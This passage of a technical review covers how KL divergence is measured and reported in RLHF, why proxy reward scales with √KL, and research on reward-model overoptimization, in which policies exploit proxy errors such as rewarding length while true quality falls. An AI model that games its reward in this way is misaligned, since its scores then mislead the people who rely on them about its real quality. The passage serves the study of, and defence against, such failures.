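KL depends on response length because it is summed over tokens. If training changes a model by an average of 0.02 nats per token, the KL is 1 nat for a 50-token response and 20 nats for a 1,000-token response. On a √KL axis, these values are 1 and 4.5. The usual measure therefore makes it look as if a model that writes essays has received far more training than one that writes short summaries, even when the average change per token is the same.

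Response length can also change during a run. If responses grow from 200 to 400 tokens while the KL per token stays at 0.02 nats, the total KL rises from 4 to 8 nats. A reader who sees only the total can't tell this from a run in which length stayed the same and the KL per token doubled.

Reporting KL per token removes this effect but brings other problems. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats regardless of response length. That is 0.037 nats per token for 50-token responses and 0.002 for 1,000-token responses, although the selection is equally strict in both cases. The per-token average is also a poor guide to individual tokens, since training often changes a few of them a lot and the rest hardly at all.

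Researchers can also compute a per-token average in two ways. The first is to divide each response's log ratio by its length and average the results, which gives every response equal weight, so short responses can dominate. The second is to divide the combined log ratio by the combined length, which gives every token equal weight. For a 10-token response with a log ratio of 2 and a 1,000-token response with a log ratio of 10, the first method gives 0.105 nats per token and the second gives 0.012. Reporting the total per response and the average length lets readers calculate the second figure.

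### What a paper needs to report

A KL value is hard to interpret, and harder to compare with another, unless the paper specifies:

- which model served as π0. After several stages of training there are several candidates, and the values for successive stages don't add up. Suppose that the training in the two-response example, with its KL of 0.51 nats, was only a first stage. A second stage that moves the probability of B from 0.50 to 0.90 has a KL of 0.37 from the first, and so does one that moves it back to 0.10. Measured from π0, the final policy is at 1.76 nats in one case and at zero in the other.
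- which prompts the researchers used, and how many responses they sampled for each. An average of 5 nats can mean 5 on every prompt, or 10 on half of them and none on the rest.
- the sampling temperature and any truncation. At a temperature of 0.5, which squares the probabilities and rescales them, the KL between the first-stage policy and π0 rises from 0.51 to 1.52 nats. Many systems also use top-p sampling, which discards the least likely tokens. If π then picks a token that π0 has discarded, the ratio has a zero in the denominator. The Qwen Pilot Team's *Sparse but Critical* (2026), a study of how reinforcement learning changes individual tokens, uses a different divergence partly for this reason.
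- whether the value is per response or per token, and which tokens count. Omitting the end marker, for example, hides any change in when the model stops.
- the direction. Mroueh also bounds KL(π0‖π) for best-of-n, by n − 1 − log n. For n = 16 that is 12.2 nats, compared with 1.84 in the usual direction.
- the estimator, the uncertainty of the result, and any smoothing or clipping that followed. For best-of-n, this includes whether the value comes from the formula or from an estimate.

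*Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models* (Raychev, Lile and Rafailov, October 2026) shows what happens when such details go missing. Raychev and colleagues trained language models on creative writing with an online form of DPO, in which another language model picked the better response from each fresh pair. When preparing the paper, they had to work from old exports of the KL measurements.

Some of the exported KL values are negative. The training code used the k3 estimator, which is never negative for any token, so sampling noise can't explain them. In the runs that compared different values of λ, the original analysis smoothed the KL curves before saving them. It used a filter that fits polynomials to neighbouring points, which can return negative values even when every measurement is positive. For the other runs, Raychev and colleagues could not fully reconstruct how the exported values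 were produced.

The exports also didn't record which checkpoint (saved stage of training) each KL value came from. The researchers recovered 752 matches by looking up each row's quality rating in a separate file, but this doesn't confirm that the original analysis paired ratings and KL values correctly. In the λ runs, the last checkpoint has no KL value. The limit on response length is also uncertain, because the original description gives 2,048 tokens while the surviving launch script has 1,500.

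The remaining values follow the expected order, with more movement under the weaker penalty. At the checkpoints with the highest quality ratings, the exported KL is 0.061 for λ = 0.1 and 0.887 for λ = 0.002. Raychev and colleagues published the values unaltered, including the negative ones, but did not use them to fit a relationship between quality and KL.

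## Why reward grows with the square root of KL

During preference training, reward rises quickly over the first few nats of KL and more slowly after that. Bai and colleagues found that reward plotted against the square root of KL is nearly a straight line. On such a line, doubling the gain in reward takes four times as much KL.

### The pattern in Anthropic's runs

Bai and colleagues trained policies of seven sizes, from 13 million to 52 billion parameters. In one set of runs, every policy trained against the same 52-billion-parameter preference model. In another, each policy trained against a preference model of its own size.

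With the large preference model, the average score rose almost linearly with √KL for much of training. The lines for policies of different sizes were roughly parallel, so a given increase in √KL raised the score by about the same amount at every policy size.

The pattern was less regular with the smaller preference models, and the policies trained against them eventually scored poorly with the 52-billion-parameter preference model. Smaller policies were also harder to train, and the researchers stopped some runs early when training became unstable. They think the likely cause is that the comparison data came from 52-billion-parameter models, so a much smaller policy's responses were unlike anything in the preference models' training data.

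They noticed similar scaling in the earlier summarization work by Stiennon and colleagues, who drew N summaries from a model and plotted the average reward of the best k against log(N/k). The similarity suggested to them that reinforcement learning changes a policy in much the same way as selecting among its samples.

Bai and colleagues called the relation striking and made three proposals, all of them explicitly conjectures:

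- If the lines really are parallel, researchers could forecast the result of training a large model. They would measure the slope on a small model and add the expected gain to the large model's score before training.
- The straight part of the line might mark the range in which training only makes the model favour some of its existing behaviours. A departure from the line might then be a sign of new skills.
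- The line might be an upper bound on the reward that any training can reach at a given KL.

### Small changes to the policy

Bai and colleagues explained the straight line with a series expansion. Suppose that training changes the probability of each response to a prompt by a small proportion:

π(y|x) = π0(y|x) · [1 + ε · h(y)]

The function h describes which responses become more or less probable, and ε is the size of the change. Since probabilities must add up to one, h averages to zero over responses sampled from π0.

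Expected reward is a sum of probabilities times rewards, so the gain is proportional to ε. It equals ε times the covariance of h and the reward under π0. KL behaves differently. Its expansion has no term in ε, because h averages to zero, and it starts with ½ · ε² · Var(h). Halving a small change therefore halves the gain in reward but divides KL by four. Eliminating ε gives

gain ≈ ρ · σ · √(2 · KL),

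where σ is the standard deviation of the reward among π0's responses to the prompt, and ρ is the correlation between h and the reward.

The gain would have no linear term if ρ or σ were zero. Bai and colleagues considered this unlikely because nobody had optimized the initial policy for the reward, so there was no reason to expect it to be at a maximum. The correlation ρ is at its maximum of 1 when training raises each response's probability in proportion to how far its reward exceeds the average.

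The exact solution of the penalized objective, which multiplies each response's probability by exp(r/λ), has ρ = 1 when λ is large. *Steered Not Stirred* (2026), a paper on steering models with a mixture of surrogate rewards, gives expansions of the gain and the KL in β = 1/λ. The gain is β times the variance of the reward, plus terms in β² and higher. The KL between two policies reweighted with different rewards is ½β² times the variance of the difference between those rewards. If one reward is constant, its policy is π0, and the two expansions combine to give a gain of σ√(2KL).

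Bai and colleagues inferred from the straight lines that most RLHF training stays in the range where the change is small. This is hard to accept if it refers to whole responses, because the expansion assumes that the ratio of a response's probability under the trained policy to its probability under π0 stays close to one. At a KL of 10 nats, this ratio is about 22,000 for a typical response from the trained policy.

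The inference is more plausible for individual tokens. Suppose a response has 200 tokens, π0 picks a good or a bad token at each position with equal probability, and the reward is the number of good tokens. The standard deviation σ of the reward is then √50, or about 7.07. The table shows the effect of training that raises the probability of a good token at every position.

| Probability of a good token | KL per response in nats | Gain in reward | σ√(2KL) |
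|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | 4.0 | 20 | 20.1 |
| 0.7 | 16.5 | 40 | 40.6 |
| 0.9 | 73.6 | 80 | 85.8 |
| 1.0 | 138.6 | 100 | 117.7 |

At 16.5 nats, a typical response has become more than ten million times as probable, yet the small-change formula is off by less than 2%. The formula is still accurate because the probability of each token has changed only from 0.5 to 0.7, and both KL and reward add up over the tokens. It fails only when the policy has almost no bad tokens left to replace.

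This example assumes that the reward builds up evenly along the response. When one early choice decides the reward, such as whether to refuse a request, the gain levels off within a few nats, because the policy soon makes the better choice almost every time.

The slope on the √KL axis is √2 · ρσ, so the lines are parallel only if ρσ is about the same for policies of every size. A shared preference model makes this more likely, since it puts all the scores on one scale. But the argument does not imply that a large model's responses to a prompt vary in score as much as a small model's do.

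Gao and colleagues provide weak evidence against using a small policy to forecast a larger one's reward, since they compared only two sizes, 1.2 billion and 6 billion parameters. Gold reward peaked at almost the same KL for both, but the larger policy had gained less by then, so a forecast from the smaller one would have been too high. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also almost the same for both, which suggests that the larger policy's proxy reward rose less too.

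### Normally distributed rewards

The small-change argument gives only an approximation. If the rewards of π0's responses follow a normal distribution, the square-root relation holds exactly for the optimal policy, however large the change.

Let the rewards for a prompt have mean μ and standard deviation σ under π0. Their density is proportional to exp(−(r − μ)²/(2σ²)), and the optimal policy multiplies it by exp(r/λ). Adding the exponents and completing the square gives

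−(r − μ)²/(2σ²) + r/λ = −(r − μ − σ²/λ)²/(2σ²) + a constant.

This is again a normal distribution with standard deviation σ, but its mean, the expected reward, is higher by σ²/λ.

To find KL, take the logarithm of the ratio between the two policies, which is r/λ − log Z. For a normal distribution, log Z = μ/λ + σ²/(2λ²). The average reward under the optimal policy is μ + σ²/λ, so

KL = (μ + σ²/λ)/λ − μ/λ − σ²/(2λ²) = σ²/(2λ²).

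Solving this for λ gives λ = σ/√(2KL), and the gain becomes

σ²/λ = σ · √(2 · KL).

With σ = 1, a penalty coefficient of λ = 1 gives a gain of 1 point at 0.5 nats. Lowering λ to 0.5 gives 2 points at 2 nats, and lowering it to 0.25 gives 4 points at 8 nats. The first nat raises the average reward by 1.41 standard deviations, while the tenth adds only 0.23.

In practice, σ differs between prompts. If the rewards are normal for each prompt and λ is the same for all of them, the average gain and the average KL still follow the formula, with σ² replaced by its average over prompts. Only the spread among responses to the same prompt counts. Differences in average reward between prompts don't contribute, because training doesn't change which prompts the policy receives. A researcher therefore needs several responses to each prompt to estimate σ.

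*BRAT* (2026), a paper on training repeatedly on the same data, gives formulas that show why the normal distribution is special. Start at π0 and reweight it by exp(τr), letting τ grow from zero to 1/λ. If V(τ) is the variance of the reward at each stage, then

gain = ∫ V(τ) dτ and KL = ∫ τ · V(τ) dτ.

Reweighting a normal distribution moves its mean but leaves its variance V unchanged, so the integrals are V/λ and V/(2λ²), and reward again grows with the square root of KL. For other distributions, the slope of reward against √KL at any point is √(2V̄), where V̄ is an average of the variance up to that point, with later stages weighted more heavily. The line bends down if the variance falls as the policy improves, and bends up if it rises. If reward has a maximum, the line must eventually bend down, because the rewards cluster near the maximum and their variance shrinks.

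### An upper bound for every policy

Mroueh proved a version of the third conjecture. The result covers every policy, whatever method produced it, and requires only that extreme rewards be about as rare under π0 as in a normal distribution. Formally, the rewards must be sub-Gaussian, which means that some σ satisfies

log(average of exp(s · (r − μ)) under π0) ≤ s²σ²/2 for every number s.

A normal distribution satisfies this with equality when σ is its standard deviation. The theorem then states that

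gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL(π‖π0)).

The proof starts from a fact about the penalized objective. With λ = 1, no policy can raise expected reward minus KL above log Z, where Z is the average of exp(reward) under π0. This holds for any reward function, so we can use s · (r − μ) as the reward, for any positive s. The fact then becomes

s · gain ≤ KL + log(average of exp(s · (r − μ)) under π0) ≤ KL + s²σ²/2.

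Dividing by s gives the bound gain ≤ KL/s + sσ²/2 for each s > 0. The bound is lowest at s = √(2KL)/σ, where both terms equal σ√(KL/2), so the gain is at most σ√(2KL).

The σ in this bound can be larger than the reward's standard deviation, so using the standard deviation for a skewed reward can set the limit too low. In the earlier two-response example, the rewards of 0 and 1 have a standard deviation of 0.30 under π0. When training moves the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.50, the expected reward rises by 0.40 at a KL of 0.51 nats, but the bound computed with the standard deviation is only 0.30. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition here is 0.43, which gives a bound of 0.43.

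If rewards lie between 0 and a maximum R, a simpler argument gives a bound of the same form. The total variation distance between two policies is the largest difference between the probabilities that they give to any set of responses. The gain is at most R times this distance, and a result known as Pinsker's inequality limits the distance to √(KL/2). As Aminian and colleagues note, it follows that

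gain ≤ R · √(KL/2).

This version needs no assumption about the shape of the distribution, but it is useful mainly when KL is small. At 2 nats the bound already equals R, the most any policy could gain. Mroueh also objects that most reward models have no maximum score, because their last layer can output any number.

The theorem supports the guess by Bai and colleagues only in part. No policy can rise above a certain straight line when reward is plotted against √KL, but the slope of that line is √2 · σ, which depends on the rewards of π0's responses. A particular run may trace a line well below this limit, so a better algorithm could still outperform that run.

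### What heavier tails permit

High rewards are sometimes more common than in a normal distribution, and training can then gain more for the same KL. Mroueh also covers sub-gamma distributions, whose tails can fall off as slowly as those of an exponential distribution. The bound then has an additional term:

gain ≤ σ · √(2 · KL) + c · KL,

where c measures how heavy the tail is. The linear term overtakes the square root once KL exceeds 2σ²/c².

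Suppose the rewards follow an exponential distribution with mean 1 and standard deviation 1. Reweighting by exp(r/λ) gives another exponential distribution with a larger mean m. The gain is m − 1, and KL is m − 1 − log m. A gain of 10 points takes 7.6 nats, compared with 50 nats for a normal distribution with the same standard deviation. The curve of reward against √KL bends upward.

This example is a problem for the second conjecture, which linked the straight line to existing behaviour. The optimal policy here only reweights responses that π0 could already write, yet its reward doesn't follow a straight line. The same is true when rewards have a maximum and the curve bends down. A departure from the line may therefore reflect only the distribution of rewards. Bai and colleagues acknowledged that the boundary between old and new behaviour is also unclear in practice. At 50 nats, a policy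 can mostly write responses that were possible under π0 but so improbable that no one would ever have seen them.

With still heavier tails, KL places no limit on reward. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) calls a distribution heavy-tailed if the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t. It proves that, for such a distribution, a policy can exceed any chosen average reward while its KL stays below any chosen positive value.

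The policy in their proof behaves like π0 almost all the time but raises the probability of a reward above t to c/t, for some constant c. This adds at least about c to the average reward. As t grows, the policy produces these rewards less often, and KL shrinks toward zero. For example, if the probability of a reward above t is 1/t² under π0, then with t equal to one million and c equal to 10, the policy raises that probability from one in a trillion to one in 100,000. The average reward rises by at least 10 points, and KL is only about 0.00015 nats.

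Kwa and colleagues also checked the tails of real reward models. They sampled 16,000 short responses from Llama 7B-chat and scored them with Starling 7B-alpha, an open reward model. The scores were roughly normal, with a longer tail on the low side, and showed no sign of a heavy upper tail. The results for sequences of random tokens were ambiguous.

Random samples reveal little about very rare responses, so the researchers also ran an automated search for token sequences with high scores. The sequences it found were too improbable to matter. A policy that produced the best of them 1% of the time would have a KL of more than 13 nats, and its average reward would rise by less than 0.03.

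This evidence supports the normal approximation at moderate values of KL. The best of 16,000 samples corresponds to a KL of about 8.7 nats under the best-of-n formula. Beyond that point, training depends on responses too rare to appear in a sample of this size, and a normal distribution that fits the sample may not describe them. KL in the runs by Bai and colleagues was typically below 100 nats, so it could have gone well past 8.7. The search also covered only one reward model.

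### The Jeffreys identity

In May 2026, Monteiro Paes and colleagues published an exact formula for the gain of the optimal policy π*:

gain = λ · [KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)]

The sum in brackets is the Jeffreys divergence, which adds the two directions of KL. The formula holds for any reward distribution, provided the quantities in it are finite.

The exact solution of the penalized objective implies that r = λ · log(π*/π0) + λ · log Z. The right-hand side averages to λ · KL(π*‖π0) + λ · log Z over responses from π*, and to −λ · KL(π0‖π*) + λ · log Z over responses from π0. Subtracting the second average from the first cancels log Z and proves the identity E_π*[r] − E_π0[r] = λ · [KL(π*‖π0) + KL(π0‖π*)].

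In the two-response example, λ = 0.455 gives KL values of 0.51 and 0.37 nats in the two directions. Their sum, 0.88, multiplied by λ is 0.40, which is exactly the gain from raising the probability of B from 0.10 to 0.50.

Monteiro Paes and colleagues write that their theorem "disproves the previously believed scaling" of reward with √KL. They also describe the earlier square-root bound as one that no policy can achieve. Normally distributed rewards are a counterexample to both claims. For these rewards, both directions of KL equal σ²/(2λ²), because the two distributions have the same variance and differ only in their means. The Jeffreys divergence is therefore σ²/λ², and the identity gives

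gain = λ · σ²/λ² = σ²/λ = σ · √(2 · KL).

The two formulas agree, and the optimal policy reaches the square-root bound exactly.

They can agree because the identity does not by itself describe how reward grows with KL(π*‖π0). It also contains λ and KL(π0‖π*), both of which change as the policy moves, in ways that depend on the distribution of rewards. Three examples show this. In the table, σ is the standard deviation under π0.

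| Rewards under π0 | λ | KL(π*‖π0) | KL(π0‖π*) | Gain | σ√(2KL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, σ = 1 | 0.5 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Exponential, σ = 1 | 1.25 | 2.39 | 0.81 | 4.00 | 2.19 |
| 0 or 1 with equal probability, σ = 0.5 | 0.2 | 0.65 | 1.81 | 0.49 | 0.57 |

The identity holds in every row. The square root is exact in the first row, far too low in the second and somewhat too high in the third. The theorem shows that the square root formula does not give the optimal gain for every reward distribution. It can still be exact for some distributions, a good approximation for others and an upper bound for all sub-Gaussian rewards. Bai and colleagues reported only an approximate relation over much of the training.

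The identity also applies only to the exact optimum for a given λ, which real runs rarely reach. Bai and colleagues used a λ of 0.001. If rewards were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, the optimal policy at that λ would have a KL of 500,000 nats, thousands of times more than their runs reached. Gao and colleagues set λ to zero in most of their runs, so there is no finite optimum unless the rewards have a maximum. Researchers therefore can't calculate the gain of such runs by putting λ and the two KL values into the identity. It is mainly useful for computing the highest reward possible at each KL, which Monteiro Paes and colleagues did using only samples from π0.

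### Where the straight line fails

Gao and colleagues found that a straight line in √KL fitted their best-of-n proxy rewards poorly. The rewards looked almost linear, but the curve bent slightly downward. They tried other formulas, and none predicted proxy reward well.

If rewards were normally distributed, the curve would bend very slightly upward. Best-of-4 would gain 1.03 standard deviations, or 91% of the bound at its KL, while best-of-16 would reach 92% and best-of-1,000 would reach 94%. The observed downward bend may mean that very high proxy rewards were rarer than in a normal distribution, as the scores from Starling 7B-alpha also suggest. Repeated responses could also cause it, since they make the best-of-n formula that Gao and colleagues used overstate KL.

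The reward curves from their reinforcement learning runs bent at low KL, which they contrasted with the results of Bai and colleagues. A few runs with very small reward models or little data also departed from the general pattern. At higher KL, proxy reward seemed to settle into roughly linear growth with √KL for both methods, and ended up higher than the formulas fitted at lower KL had predicted. The straight line is therefore useful for describing proxy reward over much of a run, but not for extrapolating it precisely.

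Even a perfectly straight line doesn't show that a run is close to the bound, because any constant ρ gives one in the small-change formula. With ρ = 0.5, the policy needs four times as much KL for the same gain as with ρ = 1, because three quarters of its KL comes from changes unrelated to the reward. To tell the two cases apart, a researcher has to estimate σ from the initial policy's responses and compare the measured slope with √2 · σ.

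A loss of variety is one way for a run to fall short. Suppose that the rewards under π0 are normal with a standard deviation of 1, and that training raises their mean by 2 points. If the spread stays the same, this takes at least 2 nats. If training also halves the spread, it takes at least 2.32 nats, although the average reward is no higher. Mroueh derived a second bound that reflects this:

gain ≤ σπ · √(2 · KL(π0‖π)),

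where σπ is the sub-Gaussian constant for the trained policy's rewards. In this example, it limits the gain to 2.10 points, while the original bound allows 2.15.

The shortfall can be large in real training. When Monteiro Paes and colleagues trained models to summarize Reddit posts and to give safe responses, both PPO and GRPO stayed well below the highest possible reward at every KL they tested, even after extensively tuning the training settings.

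## How true quality and robustness change as KL grows

The straight line in √KL describes proxy reward. Gold reward usually rises with proxy reward at first, then levels off and often falls. Researchers call it overoptimization when gold reward falls while proxy reward keeps rising.

### Two preference models from split data

Bai and colleagues looked for this problem without collecting new human judgements. They split their comparison data in half and trained a separate preference model on each half. They then trained policies against one model, the train model, and scored those policies with the other, the test model. A policy that has learned the quirks of the train model, rather than what people prefer, should score well only with the train model.

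The experiment had the same design as the runs in the previous section, with seven policy sizes and a train model that was either the largest size or the same size as the policy. It added test models of seven sizes. In all cases the train and test scores agreed closely early in training but eventually diverged, with the test score lower. Training was robust up to about 150,000 samples.

Larger preference models were more robust. After 200,000 samples, the larger test models separated good policies from poor ones much more clearly than the smaller models did.

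The test can miss errors that both preference models share, and shared errors are likely when the two halves of the data come from the same people and the same language models. A gap between the scores shows when the train score starts to overstate the policy's progress. This may happen well before further training does harm, since the test score may still be rising, only more slowly than the train score.

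Bai and colleagues also asked crowdworkers to compare models saved at different points in a run. The crowdworkers saw a much smaller improvement than the preference model had predicted. Part of this discrepancy arose because the training and test conversations were produced differently, not because the policy exploited the preference model's errors. During training, the policy wrote one response at the end of an existing conversation, whereas in the crowdworker tests the models being compared wrote all of the assistant's responses. When the researchers applied the preference model to the crowdworkers' conversations, its predictions came considerably closer to the crowdworkers' choices, though a gap remained.

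They suspected that the preference models had been trained on too few high-quality responses, since the models were less accurate when both responses in a pair had high scores. So roughly once a week, they collected comparisons of the latest policies' responses, retrained the preference model and trained a new policy. Training produces more and more good responses, which are harder to tell apart, so the final preference model picked the better response 74% of the time in the original data but only 67% of the time in the data from these newer policies.

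### A formula for gold reward

Gao and colleagues could follow gold reward much further because their 6-billion-parameter gold model replaced human judges. For each pair of responses, the gold model marked the higher-scoring one as preferred, without random noise. In the main experiments, they trained each proxy on 90,000 of these comparisons, then optimized a 1.2-billion-parameter policy against it. They shifted the gold scores so the initial policy averaged zero, and scaled them to a variance of one.

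With d = √KL, two formulas fit the gold reward:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · log d)

In both formulas, α represents the gain and β the loss that grows with distance. Both constants are fitted separately for each method and proxy. This β is unrelated to the KL penalty coefficient. For best-of-n, α is the initial slope. For reinforcement learning, it is the gold reward at a KL of 1 nat, where log d is zero.

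The reinforcement learning formula can't be right very close to π0, because its slope, α − β − β · log d, becomes infinite as d approaches zero, while the small-change argument gives a finite slope. Gao and colleagues tried replacing log d with log(1 + d), which keeps the slope finite, but the new formula was substantially worse at predicting gold reward at higher KL. They also tried replacing the logarithm with a power of d. The best fits had exponents close to zero, where a power law behaves almost like a logarithm.

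The evidence for the best-of-n formula is stronger than for the reinforcement learning one, because it correctly predicted later results. The researchers chose the formula when they had data only up to n = 1,000, or about 6 nats. They then ran best-of-n up to n = 60,000, or about 10 nats, which extended the range of d by about 30%, and the new results followed the curve. For reinforcement learning, they could only fit the constants to the low-KL part of curves they had already seen and check the fit against the rest.

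### Where the peaks lie

The KL at which gold reward peaks follows from setting the slope of each formula to zero. For best-of-n, the slope is α − 2βd, so

d = α/(2β), KL = α²/(4β²), and the peak reward is α²/(4β).

A caption in the paper gives α/(2β) as the maximum gold score, but this is the value of d at which the maximum occurs.

For reinforcement learning, the slope is zero when log d = α/β − 1, so

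d = exp(α/β − 1), KL = exp(2α/β − 2), and the peak reward is β · d.

The table applies these formulas with constants chosen for easy arithmetic, not taken from any experiment, so its two columns can't be used to judge which method is better.

| KL in nats | d | Best-of-n, α = 1, β = 0.2 | Reinforcement learning, α = 1, β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.80 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 2.00 | 1.20 | 1.45 |
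| 6.25 | 2.50 | 1.25 (peak) | 1.58 |
| 10 | 3.16 | 1.16 | 1.71 |
| 20.1 | 4.48 | 0.46 | 1.79 (peak) |
| 50 | 7.07 | out of reach | 1.54 |
| 100 | 10.00 | out of reach | 0.79 |

With best-of-n, true quality peaks here at a KL of 6.25 nats, which takes about 1,400 responses per prompt. With reinforcement learning, it peaks at about 20 nats, which best-of-n would need more than a billion responses per prompt to reach.

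Both curves are fairly flat near the top. A run that stops at a fraction x of the peak's d gets x(2 − x) of the peak reward with best-of-n and x(1 − log x) with reinforcement learning, whatever α and β are. Stopping at a quarter of the peak's KL, where x is one half, gives 75% of the peak reward with best-of-n and 85% with reinforcement learning. Overshooting by the same factor loses more reward. At four times the peak's KL, best-of-n has lost its entire gain and reinforcement learning has lost 39% of its peak gain.

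The position of the reinforcement learning peak is also hard to predict, because it depends exponentially on α/β. If β is 0.35 instead of 0.40, the peak moves from 20 nats to 41. But a developer who expected the earlier peak and stopped at 20 nats would still get 95% of the best possible gold reward.

### Why gold reward falls

An imperfect proxy doesn't by itself explain a fall. Suppose that the proxy equals gold reward plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Gao and colleagues show that the expected gold gain is then a fixed share of the proxy gain:

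gold gain = proxy gain · Var(gold) / [Var(gold) + Var(noise)]

If true quality and the proxy's error have equal variance, responses that score 2 points above average on the proxy are on average 1 point better, and the other point is chance error in the proxy score. Gold reward then rises half as fast as proxy reward, but it keeps rising. This effect is called regressional Goodhart, after Goodhart's law, the adage that a measure stops being a good one when it becomes a target.

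The researchers attribute most of the fall to a different effect, extremal Goodhart. As the policy moves away from π0, it writes responses unlike those the proxy was trained on, and patterns that held in the training data stop holding. For example, if longer answers were always better in the training data, the proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops helping. In other experiments, the researchers had seen optimized policies write very long answers when short ones would have been better. On this reading, the constant β mostly measures how badly the proxy fails on unfamiliar responses.

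The curve for a single prompt is much less smooth than the average. One prompt in the experiment asked what is full of holes but still holds water. With a 12-million-parameter proxy, best-of-10 returned "A sponge", which had a gold score of 0.48. Best-of-100 returned a confused description of a tornado, which raised the proxy score from 0.23 to 0.90 but lowered the gold score to −0.34. Best-of-30,000 returned an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55. The formulas describe an average over many prompts, so a developer can't use them to predict when the answer to a particular prompt will get worse.

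An experiment that defines the gold model's scores as correct also can't detect errors by human labelers, who may prefer responses that only appear to do what they want.

### Larger proxies, more data and fresh comparisons

Larger proxies gave higher gold rewards and later peaks. For best-of-n, α and β both changed smoothly, roughly with the logarithm of proxy size. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same α for every proxy and let only β fall as the proxy grew. Proxy size therefore had little effect on the early gains in gold reward, but a much larger effect on how far KL could grow before gold reward peaked.

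More comparisons also improved gold reward, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. New comparisons helped much more than repeated ones. Training on 2,000 comparisons gave a validation loss of 0.686, compared with 0.693 for random guessing. Training on the same data four times lowered the loss only to 0.684, while 8,000 different comparisons lowered it to 0.655. The extra passes made no difference to gold reward.

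The researchers suspected that two proxies with the same validation loss would withstand optimization equally well, whether they reached that loss through a larger model or more data. Their results only weakly supported this. If it is true, developers could estimate a proxy's robustness from its validation loss before training a policy against it.

The formula for reinforcement learning also suggests why collecting fresh comparisons during training should help. Suppose that a run covers a total distance d in k equal rounds, with a new proxy for each. If every round has the same α and β and the distances add up, the total gold reward is

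k · (d/k) · [α − β · log(d/k)] = d · (α − β · log d + β · log k).

The last term is the benefit of retraining. With the illustrative values α = 1 and β = 0.4, the formula gives 1.79 for a single round that ends at 20 nats and 3.04 if it is split into two rounds. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and it can't hold for a very large number of rounds, because each round would then stay so close to π0 that the formula fails. The assumption that α and β stay constant is also doubtful if good responses become harder to tell apart, as Bai and colleagues found.

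### The KL penalty as early stopping

In Gao and colleagues' runs, a KL penalty, which is meant to protect against these failures, acted much like early stopping. With larger penalties, KL stopped rising, and gold reward settled at about the value the unpenalized run had reached at the same KL.

At the same KL, policies trained with the KL penalty earned more proxy reward than policies trained without it, but not measurably more gold reward. The penalty therefore widened the gap between proxy and gold reward, which is why the researchers left it out of their other runs.

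*Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) seems to point the other way. It compares policies trained against an ordinary proxy with and without a KL penalty, and the penalized ones did much better. But early stopping would produce the same result, because an unpenalized policy that trains for long enough will pass its peak, while a penalized one may never reach it. To show that a penalty does more than stop the policy early, an experiment has to compare policies at the same KL. The paper also tests a proxy fine-tuned to be pessimistic, so that it no longer overrated unfamiliar responses. With this proxy, the policies trained without a penalty did better.

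Other work changes the direction in which the policy moves, as well as how far. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) steers training toward flat regions, where small changes to the model's weights have little effect on the training objective. The reward model was more accurate there, and the resulting policies won more comparisons judged by a GPT model than policies trained with a KL penalty. Periodically resetting the penalty's reference model also led to flatter regions with more accurate rewards. If the direction of training affects the reward model's accuracy this much, two policies at the same KL can have quite different gold rewards.

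### The same hump without a reward model

Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* that quality under direct preference optimization (DPO) rises and then falls as KL grows, even though DPO has no separate reward model and so no explicit proxy to exploit.

They compared DPO with two related methods, IPO and SLiC. All three work with the quantity inside the DPO loss, here called z, which is λ times the difference between the log ratios of the preferred and the rejected response. They differ in the loss that they minimize:

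- DPO uses −log σ(z), which keeps falling as z grows, so there is always something to gain from pushing the two responses further apart.
- IPO uses (z − 1)², which penalizes the policy for going past z = 1 as well as for falling short of it.
- SLiC uses max(0, 1 − z), which is zero once z reaches 1.

The researchers trained Pythia models with 1 billion, 2.8 billion and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using seven values of λ for each method. GPT-4 compared the models' summaries with human-written ones, and the researchers used the win rate as the gold reward. For all three methods, the win rate rose and then fell as KL increased. With the weaker penalties, most runs reached their highest win rate after only a quarter of the first pass through the data. After that, KL kept rising while the win rate fell.

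At the same settings, the 1-billion-parameter model reached much higher KL than the larger ones and showed signs of overoptimization almost immediately. The 6.9-billion-parameter model was less prone to overoptimization and showed little or none with IPO. IPO also ended at lower KL than the other methods for the same λ, as its fixed target for z would suggest.

The formula d(α − β · log d) fitted the win rates well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. But a quadratic in d, which Gao and colleagues used for best-of-n, fitted about as well. The results therefore support a hump-shaped curve in √KL but don't show which formula describes it. Neither formula can hold at very high KL, because both eventually predict negative win rates, which are impossible.

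Rafailov and colleagues attribute the fall to how little the comparisons constrain the policy. Suppose a prompt has three possible responses, and the data contain one person who preferred the first to the second and another who preferred the second to the first. If π0 gives these two responses equal probability, DPO's loss is lowest whenever π also gives them equal probability, whether that is 0.5 each or 0.01 each with the remaining 0.98 on the third response, which nobody has judged. Real datasets cover a tiny fraction of all possible responses, so the loss leaves a lot of room for such shifts. In a small artificial task, all three methods moved substantial probability to sequences that never appeared in the data.

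The decline was also hard to notice during training, because the DPO loss and the share of comparisons that the policy ranked correctly had little relation to the win rate. Length explains only part of the decline. When the researchers corrected for the tendency to write longer summaries, the curve changed shape but quality still fell at high KL.

### How much KL the comparisons can support

If the proxy fails because it was trained on too little data, a larger dataset should allow a larger KL budget. Gao and colleagues found no clean formula for this relationship. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, propose one in which the gain in gold reward grows with the square root of either KL or the logarithm of the number of comparisons, whichever is smaller.

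Their model treats the rewards of possible responses as independent draws from a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Each response has a probability p of being a suitable answer to a given prompt, so p describes how far comparisons made for one prompt help with another. With M comparisons, no policy can gain more than

σ · √(2 · min{KL, log(1 + 2pM)}).

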